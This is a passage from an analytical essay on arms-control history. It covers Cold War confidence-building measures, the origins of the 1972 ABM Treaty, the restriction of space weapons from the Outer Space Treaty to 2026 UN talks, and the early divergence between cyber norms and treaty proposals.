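All of this depends on people using the channel. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A channel for AI incidents could go unanswered in the same way. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States and China already have understandings with much the same mechanisms as the Incidents at Sea agreement. Dangerous encounters between their forces have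 continued, so good mechanisms are evidently not enough to prevent them.

These measures also do not restrain a government that has decided to attack. In February 2022 Ukraine used the successor to the Stockholm rules to ask Russia to explain its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer, which gave Ukraine one more sign that an attack was coming, and it invaded less than two weeks later.

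States have mostly adopted such measures when relations were already improving. The hotline came in the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Incidents at Sea agreement at a friendly summit, and the Stockholm rules and the Risk Reduction Centers under Gorbachev. Sceptics conclude that the measures are a result of better relations and not a cause of them. This is less convincing about what happens after adoption, since the navies kept using their agreement in 1980 and 1983, when relations were poor.

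Open Skies fits the sceptics' case best. In 1992, 37 years after Eisenhower's speech and after the Cold War had ended, European and North American states signed a treaty allowing observation flights. As relations with Russia worsened, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

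## Did the theorists' ideas produce the treaties?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a good test of whether theory leads to agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend most of their people against nuclear missiles, which seems strange without the theory that defences can make war more likely. But "produced" could mean that the theorists' ideas started the talks, that they shaped the terms, or only that they gave leaders a respectable justification for a bargain they wanted for other reasons.

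### What the treaty allowed

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned missile defenses covering a whole country. Each side could keep two sites with 100 interceptors each, one protecting its capital and the other a field of long-range missiles, according to TheCollector's *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat*. The two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The United States did so in 2002.

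Strategists had two objections to missile defences. First, if both countries built them, each would want more missiles to get through the other's defences, and then more interceptors to stop the other's extra missiles. Second, a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a country had left after being hit, which would make striking first more tempting.

### From refusal to agreement

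The United States had to decide about missile defence because of what its rivals were building. In December 1966 the Defense Department's draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), listed a Soviet missile defence being built around Moscow, faster Soviet deployment of missiles in hardened silos, and a Chinese test of a nuclear-armed missile. On 4 January Johnson discussed missile defence with his military chiefs. Several scientists who had advised presidents, including James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, also attended, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967).

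Johnson had reasons of his own to want a limit. Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and a large domestic programme, and an ABM race would be expensive and unpopular. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. A deal with Moscow would solve both problems, and it suited McNamara's strategy of assured destruction.

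Johnson and McNamara put the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The State Department's summary, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that it went badly. Over lunch on 23 June, McNamara proposed limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin seems to have heard a proposal to limit defences alone, and said he would agree only if the two governments considered the whole arms race. He was still "shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and complained of a "commercial approach". Two days later he added that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the Vietnam War went on. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that the Soviet Union needed its defences against American missiles, according to Time's *Foreign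 Relations*.

The setting was part of the trouble. A letter sent from Moscow to Secretary of State Dean Rusk that August, released by the National Security Archive (1967), reports a conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington. Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, and had found him much more convincing in private. The lunch also ended before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin hinted at a long argument inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of a deal could raise technical points that a diplomat could not answer.

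Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, too late for Johnson to hold them, and they began under Nixon in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed limiting each side to one or two ABM sites, and the Soviet delegation accepted the principle immediately. Its main interest was now in limiting American defences, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. A framework agreed on 20 May 1971 linked the two subjects, and a year later Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. To judge what the theorists' ideas achieved, we need to know why the Soviet position changed so much in about three years.

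### Adler's epistemic community

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, makes the best-known case that the theorists' ideas produced the treaties. He credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values and beliefs about cause and effect, agree on how to judge evidence, and want the same policy adopted. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on experts' models of how such a war might start and how to prevent it.

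Adler describes a kind of evolution in which American experts developed the ideas, the US government selected them over rival ideas as a basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty. The expert community consisted of several factions that disagreed about a good deal but had common opponents, such as those who thought a nuclear war could be won. Adler offers this account as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that states' behavior depends mainly on how power is distributed among them.

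The American half of this is well supported. Wiesner, for example, wrote that working on a government study in the 1950s had convinced him that protecting the American people in a nuclear war was not feasible, and a decade later he was present when Johnson discussed missile defence. But if a government chooses among rival ideas, its choice also needs explaining, and the reasons may have more to do with budgets and elections than with theory.

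The ideas' spread to Moscow is harder to show. Adler cites an observation that Western delegates at the 1958 Geneva talks often expected to win over the other side by logical argument. McNamara tried this at Glassboro, with his government's authority behind him, and did not persuade Kosygin. If the ideas did reach Soviet leaders, they more likely came through people those leaders already trusted.

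### The Pugwash conferences

From 1957, some Soviet scientists met Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, the most famous example of Track II diplomacy, which means unofficial talks between experts from rival states. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. The conferences led to smaller private meetings and a joint study group on disarmament.

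The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, makes the fullest argument that these contacts changed Soviet policy. For the ABM Treaty, the argument has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker as it goes along:

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists came to see missile defences as dangerous | They reached this view themselves and then took it to the meetings | Strong |
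| They persuaded influential Soviet scientists | The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964, but more sympathetic later that year after further private talks | Strong |
| Those scientists took the argument to Soviet leaders | They had excellent connections, but hardly any record survives of what they said | Weak |
| The argument changed the leaders' decision | Soviet officials began to talk about stability, but they also had other reasons to sign | Weak |

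Later testimony from Soviet scientists supports the second step. Von Hippel (2013) describes a letter in which a group of them largely credited American physicists with persuading leading Soviet colleagues, in the late 1960s, that missile defences would not work and would feed the arms race. They wrote it in the 1980s while opposing a new American defence programme, so they had a reason to remind the Americans of that argument, but their account fits what the American participants remembered. A few Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defences through their own thinking and reading American publications, so the idea might have spread without Pugwash. Meeting in person probably helped, because Americans could explain why a limit would be good for the Soviet Union and try again if they failed at first.

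The evidence for the third step is mostly that Soviet scientists had the opportunity to influence their leaders. Soviet leaders respected their senior scientists and saw them often. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs while a military official argued against it, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the joint study group. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, drafted a report for the Academy of Sciences in which he credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Evangelista (2023) quotes the report in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. The report shows that a well-placed insider was willing to make this claim to his superiors, although he was describing his own movement's achievements.

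The fourth step depends on what Soviet leaders thought of their own missile defences by about 1970. If they still expected the defences to work, they were giving up something valuable, and the scientists' warnings may have persuaded them to do so. If their advisers had already told them that an effective defence was out of reach, they could sign a popular agreement and give up almost nothing. The surviving evidence does not show which they believed. Soviet leaders could also have learned the stability argument from American officials during the talks, and may have used its language mainly to show that they were ready to negotiate.

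Pugwash is also a favorable example, and anyone who picks a dialogue because a treaty followed it will tend to overrate dialogues in general. The choice is easier to defend if the aim is to see how such talks can work, or how much the most successful ones achieve. Even if Pugwash contributed to the treaty, it may not have been necessary. It was clearly not enough alone, because the treaty also needed formal negotiations and a private channel between Dobrynin and Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. There is little sign that Pugwash affected the interim agreement on offensive missiles, which may have mattered more to the arms race.

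Few historians have checked any of this independently. Many of the relevant records remain classified, and informal talks leave few traces. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, call Evangelista's book the only in-depth study to set the Soviet group within international politics. They judge that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Influence on the climate of opinion seems likely for the ABM Treaty, because Soviet leaders came to understand the American argument in the years when their own scientists were making it. It is much less clear that they would have refused to sign without that influence.

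### Wilson's challenge

Adler and Evangelista both treat the American experts as a force for restraint. In *Strange stability*, Wilson (2025) thinks this is largely a myth. He summarises his three main arguments in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*.

Wilson finds that American strategists were calling for protected retaliatory weapons before anyone had a theory of strategic stability, so they did not derive the policy from the theory. He also finds that they applied the theory flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to defend policies they preferred on other grounds. Many of them worked for the institutions that developed weapons, including successful contractors, and they consistently recommended more research. In Wilson's view, they also put much effort into dismissing disarmament as unrealistic, which was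 convenient for their employers.

Matias (2026), a technology researcher, recounts an example from Wilson's book *Strange Stability*. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* opposing a missile-defence system, and it became a model of scientists standing up to the military. According to Wilson, their first draft had supported the system, and they changed it after a lot of pressure from the magazine's editors. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Wilson describes the outlook of such scientists as "development without deployment".

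The ABM Treaty fits that phrase fairly well, since it restricted what each side could deploy but left considerable room for research. But Wilson's evidence is more about where the ideas came from than what effect they had. An argument adopted for convenience can still persuade a president, and financial ties do not make it wrong. The people who insisted on keeping research and testing were mostly Pentagon officials. Government advocates of stability had pushed for a complete ban on ABMs, partly because it would also have prohibited testing and made cheating easier to detect.

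Wilson and Adler both show a government relying on experts about a kind of war that nobody had experienced. Adler emphasises that this reliance let a new idea into policy, while Wilson emphasises that it gave experts with interests of their own unusual power over which ideas the government adopted.

### What Nixon wanted

Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on restoring American superiority, and he wanted to build an ABM system. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a twelve-site system. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that any ABM deployment would upset the balance with Moscow.

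Congress did a lot to settle the argument. That August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, which passed only on the vice-president's casting vote. Cameron explains that opponents attacked the system's cost and doubted that it would work, at a time when anger over Vietnam had turned many Americans against military programmes. By autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not fund twelve sites soon. They began to favour a strict treaty that would stop the Soviet Union from building more sites than Congress would allow the United States. Pentagon officials who wanted military advantage had arrived at almost the same proposal as Smith and Rogers, who wanted stability.

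The Americans did not hold to the offer they had made in April 1970. When senators seemed willing to pay for more missile-defense sites that year, Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon wanted four American sites for every Soviet one, and later it wanted thousands of short-range interceptors around American missile silos while the Soviets kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

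The same competition left its mark on the rest of the treaty, as Maurer shows:

| Term | Who wanted it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low limits on sites | Smith and Rogers, and for a time Laird and Packard | Stability for the first pair, congressional limits for the second |
| An American site rather than none | Laird and Packard | To gain experience of running ABMs |
| Some testing allowed | The Pentagon | To keep later deployment possible |
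| A right to withdraw | The Pentagon and National Security Council staff | To leave when conditions improved |

*Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, states openly that the United States could leave the treaty if Soviet missiles came to threaten American retaliatory forces, and that it would meanwhile "gain time to develop hard-site defense", meaning interceptors around missile silos.

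Cameron adds reasons that had little to do with either school. By late 1970 Nixon had found no way out of Vietnam and made little progress with China, and he wanted to show voters a success before the 1972 election. He also had to reassure European allies, who had relied on American nuclear superiority and could see it disappearing. The interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missile launchers to the Americans' 1,056. The administration therefore pressed ahead with multiple warheads, a new submarine missile and a new bomber, partly to convince allies and conservatives that the United States still led in technology.

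### Starting, shaping or justifying

The theorists' ideas helped to start the talks on the American side. Soviet deployments and the cost of an arms race determined when Johnson acted, but he could have responded by building more weapons. McNamara's strategy gave him a reason to think that a mutual limit would be safer as well as cheaper, though cost alone might have led him to the same proposal.

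The theorists' ideas are a weaker explanation of why Moscow agreed to negotiate. McNamara's argument changed little between 1967 and 1970, but the military situation changed a lot. The Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles, and *Three and A Half Powers* holds that Soviet awareness of this parity increased Moscow's interest in talks. The United States, meanwhile, had started work on a missile defence that might turn out better than the Soviet one. Both changes gave Soviet leaders a reason to want limits whether or not they accepted the theory. The scientists stayed in contact with their leaders over the same years and may also have influenced them, but there is no good way to separate that influence from the effects of the military changes.

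There is better evidence that the ideas shaped the terms, though only in outline. Stability theory explains why officials such as Smith and Rogers wanted to limit defences at all, and why they pressed for a stricter treaty than the one Nixon signed. It does not explain the details. The number of sites owed much to Congress and to Soviet insistence on equality, and the provisions on testing and withdrawal came mainly from people who hoped to build a larger system later. The theory may also have influenced the treaty indirectly, by giving senators another reason to oppose Safeguard. But they had many other reasons, and some of the public opposition came from people who simply did not want missile sites near their homes.

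Nixon's public and private statements are good evidence that the ideas served as justification. After the summit he told Congress that the agreements reduced "the level of fear by reducing the causes of fear", which could have come from Schelling. But he shared many of the critics' doubts about the deal, and a few weeks before signing he had said privately that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. The ideas were more than a justification, however, because McNamara had made the same argument to Kosygin five years earlier, when there was no agreement to defend, and Rogers and Smith made it inside the government.

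Later events give reason to doubt that either government had been persuaded. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, points out that the two had changed places by the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to test defences in space and argued for a looser reading of the treaty, while the Soviet Union opposed this. The Soviet Union had resisted limits in 1967, when it was building a defence and the United States had not yet decided to build one, but it supported them once the American programme was more advanced. National interests explain that pattern more simply than persuasion does, but they do not explain why some American officials wanted strict limits in 1969, when their own country had the better technology.

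## Why were some space weapons restricted early and others never?

National interest also explains much of what happened in space. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear bombs in orbit, which neither much wanted to do anyway. They never agreed to limit anti-satellite weapons, which both were building.

### Sputnik and the freedom to fly over

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It passed over most of the world's countries, and no government formally objected. A state controls the air above its territory, but nobody had settled how high that control reached. President Eisenhower's advisers had been considering the question since 1955, because they wanted spy satellites and expected Moscow to object. One idea was to set a precedent by launching a harmless scientific satellite first. Sputnik set that precedent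 instead, and four days after the launch Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

In June 1962 Soviet diplomats proposed a UN declaration that would have banned using satellites to gather intelligence on other countries. But the Soviet Union had put its own camera into orbit in April 1962, and it dropped the demand in the autumn of 1963. In 1964 Khrushchev offered to show a visiting former American senator his photographs of US bases.

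In 1962 the Pentagon stopped announcing what its military satellites were for. This made it easier for Khrushchev to tolerate them, because he did not have to explain in public why he did. The arrangement was the kind of simple, unwritten limit that Schelling had expected to work, and it lasted about nine years before the 1972 agreements protected satellites as "national technical means".

### Starfish Prime

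On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Stassinopoulos (2015) explains in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* that the explosion released a vast number of electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites that crossed the belt absorbed more radiation on every orbit, which ruined their solar cells and electronics.

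The damage took weeks to build up. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010) reports that the solar cells on two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, lost 22 per cent of their output within a month. One satellite stopped working after 24 days and the other after 36. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion. It received about a hundred times the radiation its designers expected and failed permanently in February 1963.

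Nobody knows exactly how many satellites were damaged. Stassinopoulos counted seven lost within months, while Conrad and colleagues counted at least eight damaged, at a time when 24 were in orbit or about to be launched. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center listed at least six, including a British satellite and a Soviet one. The lists differ partly because some include only failures and others include any damage. There is also little public information about what happened to secret satellites.

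The radiation also threatened astronauts. In September 1962 the Kennedy administration postponed further high-altitude tests until after Walter Schirra's spaceflight. An air force spokesman later said that the remaining Starfish radiation would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 kilometres.

A state that set off a bomb in space would therefore damage its own satellites along with everyone else's, which gave both superpowers a reason to include space in the 1963 test ban. This risk is a weaker explanation for the later treaty's ban on bombs in orbit, because the Starfish bomb went up on a missile and never entered orbit, and the treaty does not cover missiles.

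### What Article IV bans

The ban on orbiting bombs began as a political promise. President Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 10 October 1963. A week later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by acclamation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomed the U.S. and Soviet governments' stated intention not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all other states to show the same restraint. It was not legally binding and did not provide for inspectors.

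The Outer Space Treaty, signed on 27 January 1967, made the promise binding. Its Article IV sets stricter rules for the Moon than for orbit:

| | In orbit or elsewhere in open space | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | No stationing | No stationing |
| Conventional weapons | No rule | No testing |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | No rule | Banned |
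| Use only for peaceful purposes | Not required by Article IV | Required |

Article IV bans placing weapons of mass destruction in space, but a country may design and build them, keep them on the ground, and fire nuclear missiles through space at a target. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, although most people take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some analysts think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes could rule out every kind of weapon in space. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which requires peaceful use only of the Moon and other celestial bodies. The article also does not mention missiles fired at satellites from the ground, jammers or lasers.

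The Soviet Union used one of the gaps in the late 1960s, when it tested and deployed a missile that put its warhead into a low orbit and brought it down before it had circled the Earth once. In November 1967 McNamara said that this did not break the treaty, because the warhead never completed an orbit and the Soviets had presumably not used live warheads in tests.

### Why the superpowers could agree

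Bombs in orbit were poor weapons. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turns by 22.5 degrees, so the next pass is over different ground. It comes near a given city perhaps twice a day. A missile in a silo could be launched at any time and reach the same city within about half an hour. To match one missile, a country would need many bombs in orbit. Its enemy could predict their paths, and any of them could fall on the wrong country if something failed.

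Verification also mattered less because these weapons had little value. A few hidden bombs would have changed little between two countries with hundreds of missiles each. American military chiefs told the Senate in 1967 that they could not be sure of detecting a bomb in orbit, but the Senate still approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

The small number of countries involved also helped. In 1963 only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. At the end of 1967 only 128 satellites were working, compared with about 16,810 now, according to astronomer Jonathan McDowell's figures in ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). Companies own many of today's satellites.

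The weapons' low military value seems the best of these explanations. An agreement on anti-satellite weapons would have needed just as few countries, and both superpowers' satellites were vulnerable, yet neither gave those weapons up. The Soviet missile also suggests that Moscow was willing to use orbit when it saw a military benefit.

### The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

From 1964 the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island that could destroy a satellite, though the Starfish Prime nuclear test had shown that such weapons might damage American satellites too. The Soviet Union tried a more precise weapon, a spacecraft that flew close to a target satellite and exploded, spraying it with metal fragments. It began testing this weapon in 1968, paused after 1971 and resumed in 1976.

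President Jimmy Carter's government responded by developing a small missile to be fired from a fighter aircraft, while also offering talks. Negotiators met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern the following January and in Vienna that spring. They disagreed about several things:

- Soviet delegates wanted to treat the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, as an anti-satellite weapon, because it could approach a satellite and pick it up.
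- They also wanted the agreement to protect only the two parties' satellites, which would have left out China's and those of American allies.
- The Americans wanted the Soviet interceptor dismantled, but some in the Pentagon did not want to give up testing before they had a weapon of their own.

Limits on anti-satellite weapons were much harder to verify than a ban on bombs in orbit. In the 1970s each side relied on a fairly small number of military satellites, so a dozen hidden interceptors could have done serious harm. The talks ended in June 1979 without an agreement, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December removed any prospect of a fourth round.

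Some restraint followed without a treaty. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space. After an American fighter shot down an old US satellite in September 1985, Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also held off. Neither side had to define a weapon, because Congress was restricting tests that everybody could see.

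### What counts as a space weapon?

Almost anything that can steer in orbit can do damage there. A one-kilogram object that hits a satellite at ten kilometres a second carries about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT.

One way to define a space weapon is by its purpose. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, describes offensive counterspace capabilities as those meant to deceive, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy space systems. But other governments cannot observe what a satellite is for. In 2022 a Chinese satellite that could grab other spacecraft towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way. It could presumably tow away someone else's working satellite too. The UN's register of space objects does not resolve such cases, because states have to report only an object's general function.

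Defining a weapon by what it can do would solve that problem but cover far too much, including repair satellites and many missile defences. In February 2008, for example, the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan dealt with a similar difficulty with uranium by proposing international ownership, but that would be hard to do with satellites today because so many private companies depend on them.

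Russia and China proposed a treaty in February 2008 and revised it in 2014. States would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against objects there. The draft defined a weapon largely by purpose, as a device made or converted to do harm.

The United States had two main objections. First, the draft let countries develop, test and stockpile ground-based missiles that could hit satellites. China had fired one in January 2007 at an old weather satellite, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Second, the draft left verification to a possible later protocol. Supporters replied that the ban on using force would also cover attacks from the ground, and that states could work out verification once they had agreed on the principle.

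The first objection is strong, because a country could keep its promise throughout peacetime and still have the missiles ready when a war began. The draft also suited its sponsors, Russia and China, because it would have stopped the United States from putting missile interceptors in orbit while allowing them to keep their ground-based weapons. However, a better draft probably would not have persuaded the United States in 2008. The American space policy issued two years earlier opposed any new legal limits on the country's use of space.

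A separate Russian resolution in December 2014 asked states not to be the first to put weapons in space. Lele (2026), in *The dilemma of space weaponization*, reports that it passed by 126 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions. Lele thinks the United States missed a chance to delay an arms race by ignoring it. The resolution might have helped, but it had the same difficulties with definition and verification.

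### From objects to conduct

Governments could not agree on which objects to ban, so some turned to rules about behaviour. In 2013 a UN group of experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a list of voluntary transparency measures. States would share their space policies, warn each other about risky manoeuvres and uncontrolled re-entries, and invite visitors to launch sites. These measures were much like the confidence-building measures that armies and navies had used since the 1970s.

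In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way five months earlier, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had tested such a missile in 2019, abstained.

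The pledge avoids the problem of defining a space weapon because it rules out an event, the destruction of a satellite in a missile test. Any country with good radar can see a satellite break up, so verification needs no inspectors. But a country that makes the pledge can still keep its missiles, test them against an empty point in space, or develop satellites that attack other satellites. The United States also gave up little, since it had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. Russia and China could therefore complain that the pledge left its sponsor's own weapons alone, as Washington had complained about their draft treaty.

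### Where things stood in late 2026

Even the 1967 ban is in some doubt. In early 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a new anti-satellite weapon, which SatNews' *What we know about Russia's alleged nuclear anti-satellite weapon* (2024) describes as a device that would use a nuclear explosion to disable satellites. Russia denied it. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop such weapons for placement there. The second request would have gone further than Article IV. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that the Council should oppose all weapons in space. Russia's own draft to that effect failed in May, with seven votes for and seven against.

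The suspicion has since grown. *Outer Space Arms Race* (Hall, 2026), an article for a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, describes press reports in November 2026 that intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite within 60 days. The Russian embassy in Berlin also denied this, and nobody has independently confirmed the claim. The treaty offers little help in checking it, because the right to visit other countries' facilities applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article IV clearly prohibits launching such a satellite but not building one.

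The United States has also become more open about its own weapons. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the air force secretary, said the country had weapons in orbit to protect its forces, but did not say what they were. If they are conventional, as Lele assumes, the treaty allows them. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reported in December that senior American defence officials had acknowledged a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

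Missile defence is another obstacle to restricting space weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited space-based defences, but it is no longer in force. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, thought the United States was unlikely to accept a general cap on interceptors. She found more promise in a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former American nuclear official, for the United States and Russia to exchange ten-year plans for their missile defences and give perhaps three years' notice of changes. Such notice could ease fears of a sudden build-up, but it would not address the objection that the defences might be effective.

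The UN talks have made little progress. Until 2025 there were two working groups, one on norms of behaviour and one on further practical measures, which Russia favoured. The General Assembly replaced them with a single group that meets for two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). The European Union has tried to bridge the two approaches by supporting norms now and binding agreements later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026). Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026) reports that the group's fourth session, in November 2026, ended the second year of talks with very little achieved. A month earlier, 180 states had voted for a resolution on preventing an arms race in space and only the United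 States and Israel had voted against it, so broad support evidently does not guarantee that the leading space powers will agree.

### Is there a theory of deterrence for space?

Strategists have written about deterrence in space for years, but they have not produced anything as widely accepted as the nuclear theory of the early 1960s. Lele goes somewhat too far in arguing that the United States has put weapons in orbit without a coherent framework for using them as a deterrent.

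That theory fits space badly. Losing satellites can be serious, but as Lele says, it would not usually threaten a state's survival the way nuclear retaliation does. A country that relies heavily on satellites to direct its forces abroad also has more to lose from trading attacks on satellites than one fighting near home, so the threat of losing its own satellites may not deter the second country much.

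A victim may not know it has been attacked. Conrad and colleagues note that natural radiation has upset, degraded or destroyed scores of satellites. Two Canadian communications satellites lost the circuits that kept their antennas pointing the right way, and one was unusable for seven months. If an enemy caused a similar failure during a crisis, engineers might need days to work out the cause, and a government could hardly retaliate before then.

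Secrecy is another problem, because opponents who do not know what a weapon can do have less reason to fear it. Officials have argued, however, that describing the American weapons would spoil the surprise.

Satellites also make poor retaliatory forces. They follow predictable paths and have little protection, so the side that attacks first may gain much. This resembles the unstable missile balance that worried Wohlstetter and Schelling. One remedy is to divide a task among hundreds of small satellites, so that destroying a few achieves little. A nuclear explosion in orbit could undo that protection because its radiation would reach many of them. Conrad and colleagues concluded that such an explosion put satellites in low orbit at serious risk, but that only very large bombs threatened the higher satellites used for navigation.

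Satellites that watch for missile launches are the most dangerous targets, because their owner may take an attack on them as the start of a nuclear war. Péczeli describes a proposal for the United States, Russia and China to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites. An attacker approaching at 100 metres a second would take almost two hours to cover that distance, and one approaching at a kilometre a second would take about twelve minutes. The rule would give the owner some warning, though it would not stop a determined attacker. Each government could use its own sensors to check whether the others were keeping their distance, without having to know what their satellites were for.

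## Why did cyber weapons get norms but no treaty limits?

Radar can show a government that a rival's satellite is approaching one of its own, but a government may not notice for months that someone has entered its computers. Even then, it may not know who did it or whether they came to spy or to cause damage. States have agreed on some norms for cyberspace, meaning shared expectations about conduct that are not legally binding. No treaty limits the cyber weapons they can build, although Russia has been pressing for one since around 2000.

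### Two early ideas

Two RAND researchers, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993), published one of the first theories of cyber conflict when only a few million people used the internet. *Cyberwar Is Coming!* argued that the side that knew more and could keep its enemy uninformed would win future wars. It used "cyberwar" for armed forces disrupting or destroying each other's information and communication systems, and "netwar" for attempts to change what a whole society knows or believes. The theory was mainly about how to win, and drew on examples from the Mongols to the German Blitzkrieg.

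Five years later, in September 1998, Russia sent the UN a draft resolution that suggested considering a legal ban on the most dangerous "information weapons". The version that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 4 December, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), only asked states for their views on definitions and possible principles.

A proposal for limits existed about twelve years before the public learned of Stuxnet, a malicious program that destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and that many analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. The early proposal did not lead to a treaty, partly because the two sides meant different things by security.

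### "Information security" or "cybersecurity"?

American and European officials usually talk about cybersecurity, which means protecting computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers what people read and watch. The threats listed in their 2009 agreement with four Central Asian states include information harmful to another country's political system or to its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". In Arquilla and Ronfeldt's terms, "information security" covers netwar as well as cyberwar.

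In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes that Americans saw Twitter and YouTube as matters of personal freedom, while officials in Beijing or Tehran saw them as instruments of attack. He also writes that the United States feared a treaty on information security would make censorship look legitimate.

The United States also had military objections. Russia wanted to ban states from planting hidden code that they could activate in a war. American officials replied that nobody could verify such a ban, and that banning offensive measures could weaken defence against attacks already under way. They also thought that a promise not to strike first would bind a law-abiding country more than a closed one. That argument suited American interests, since by most accounts the United States led the world in the military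 use of computer networks and would have given up the most under a treaty. But it also depended on networks more than most countries did, so it had something to gain from limits that worked.

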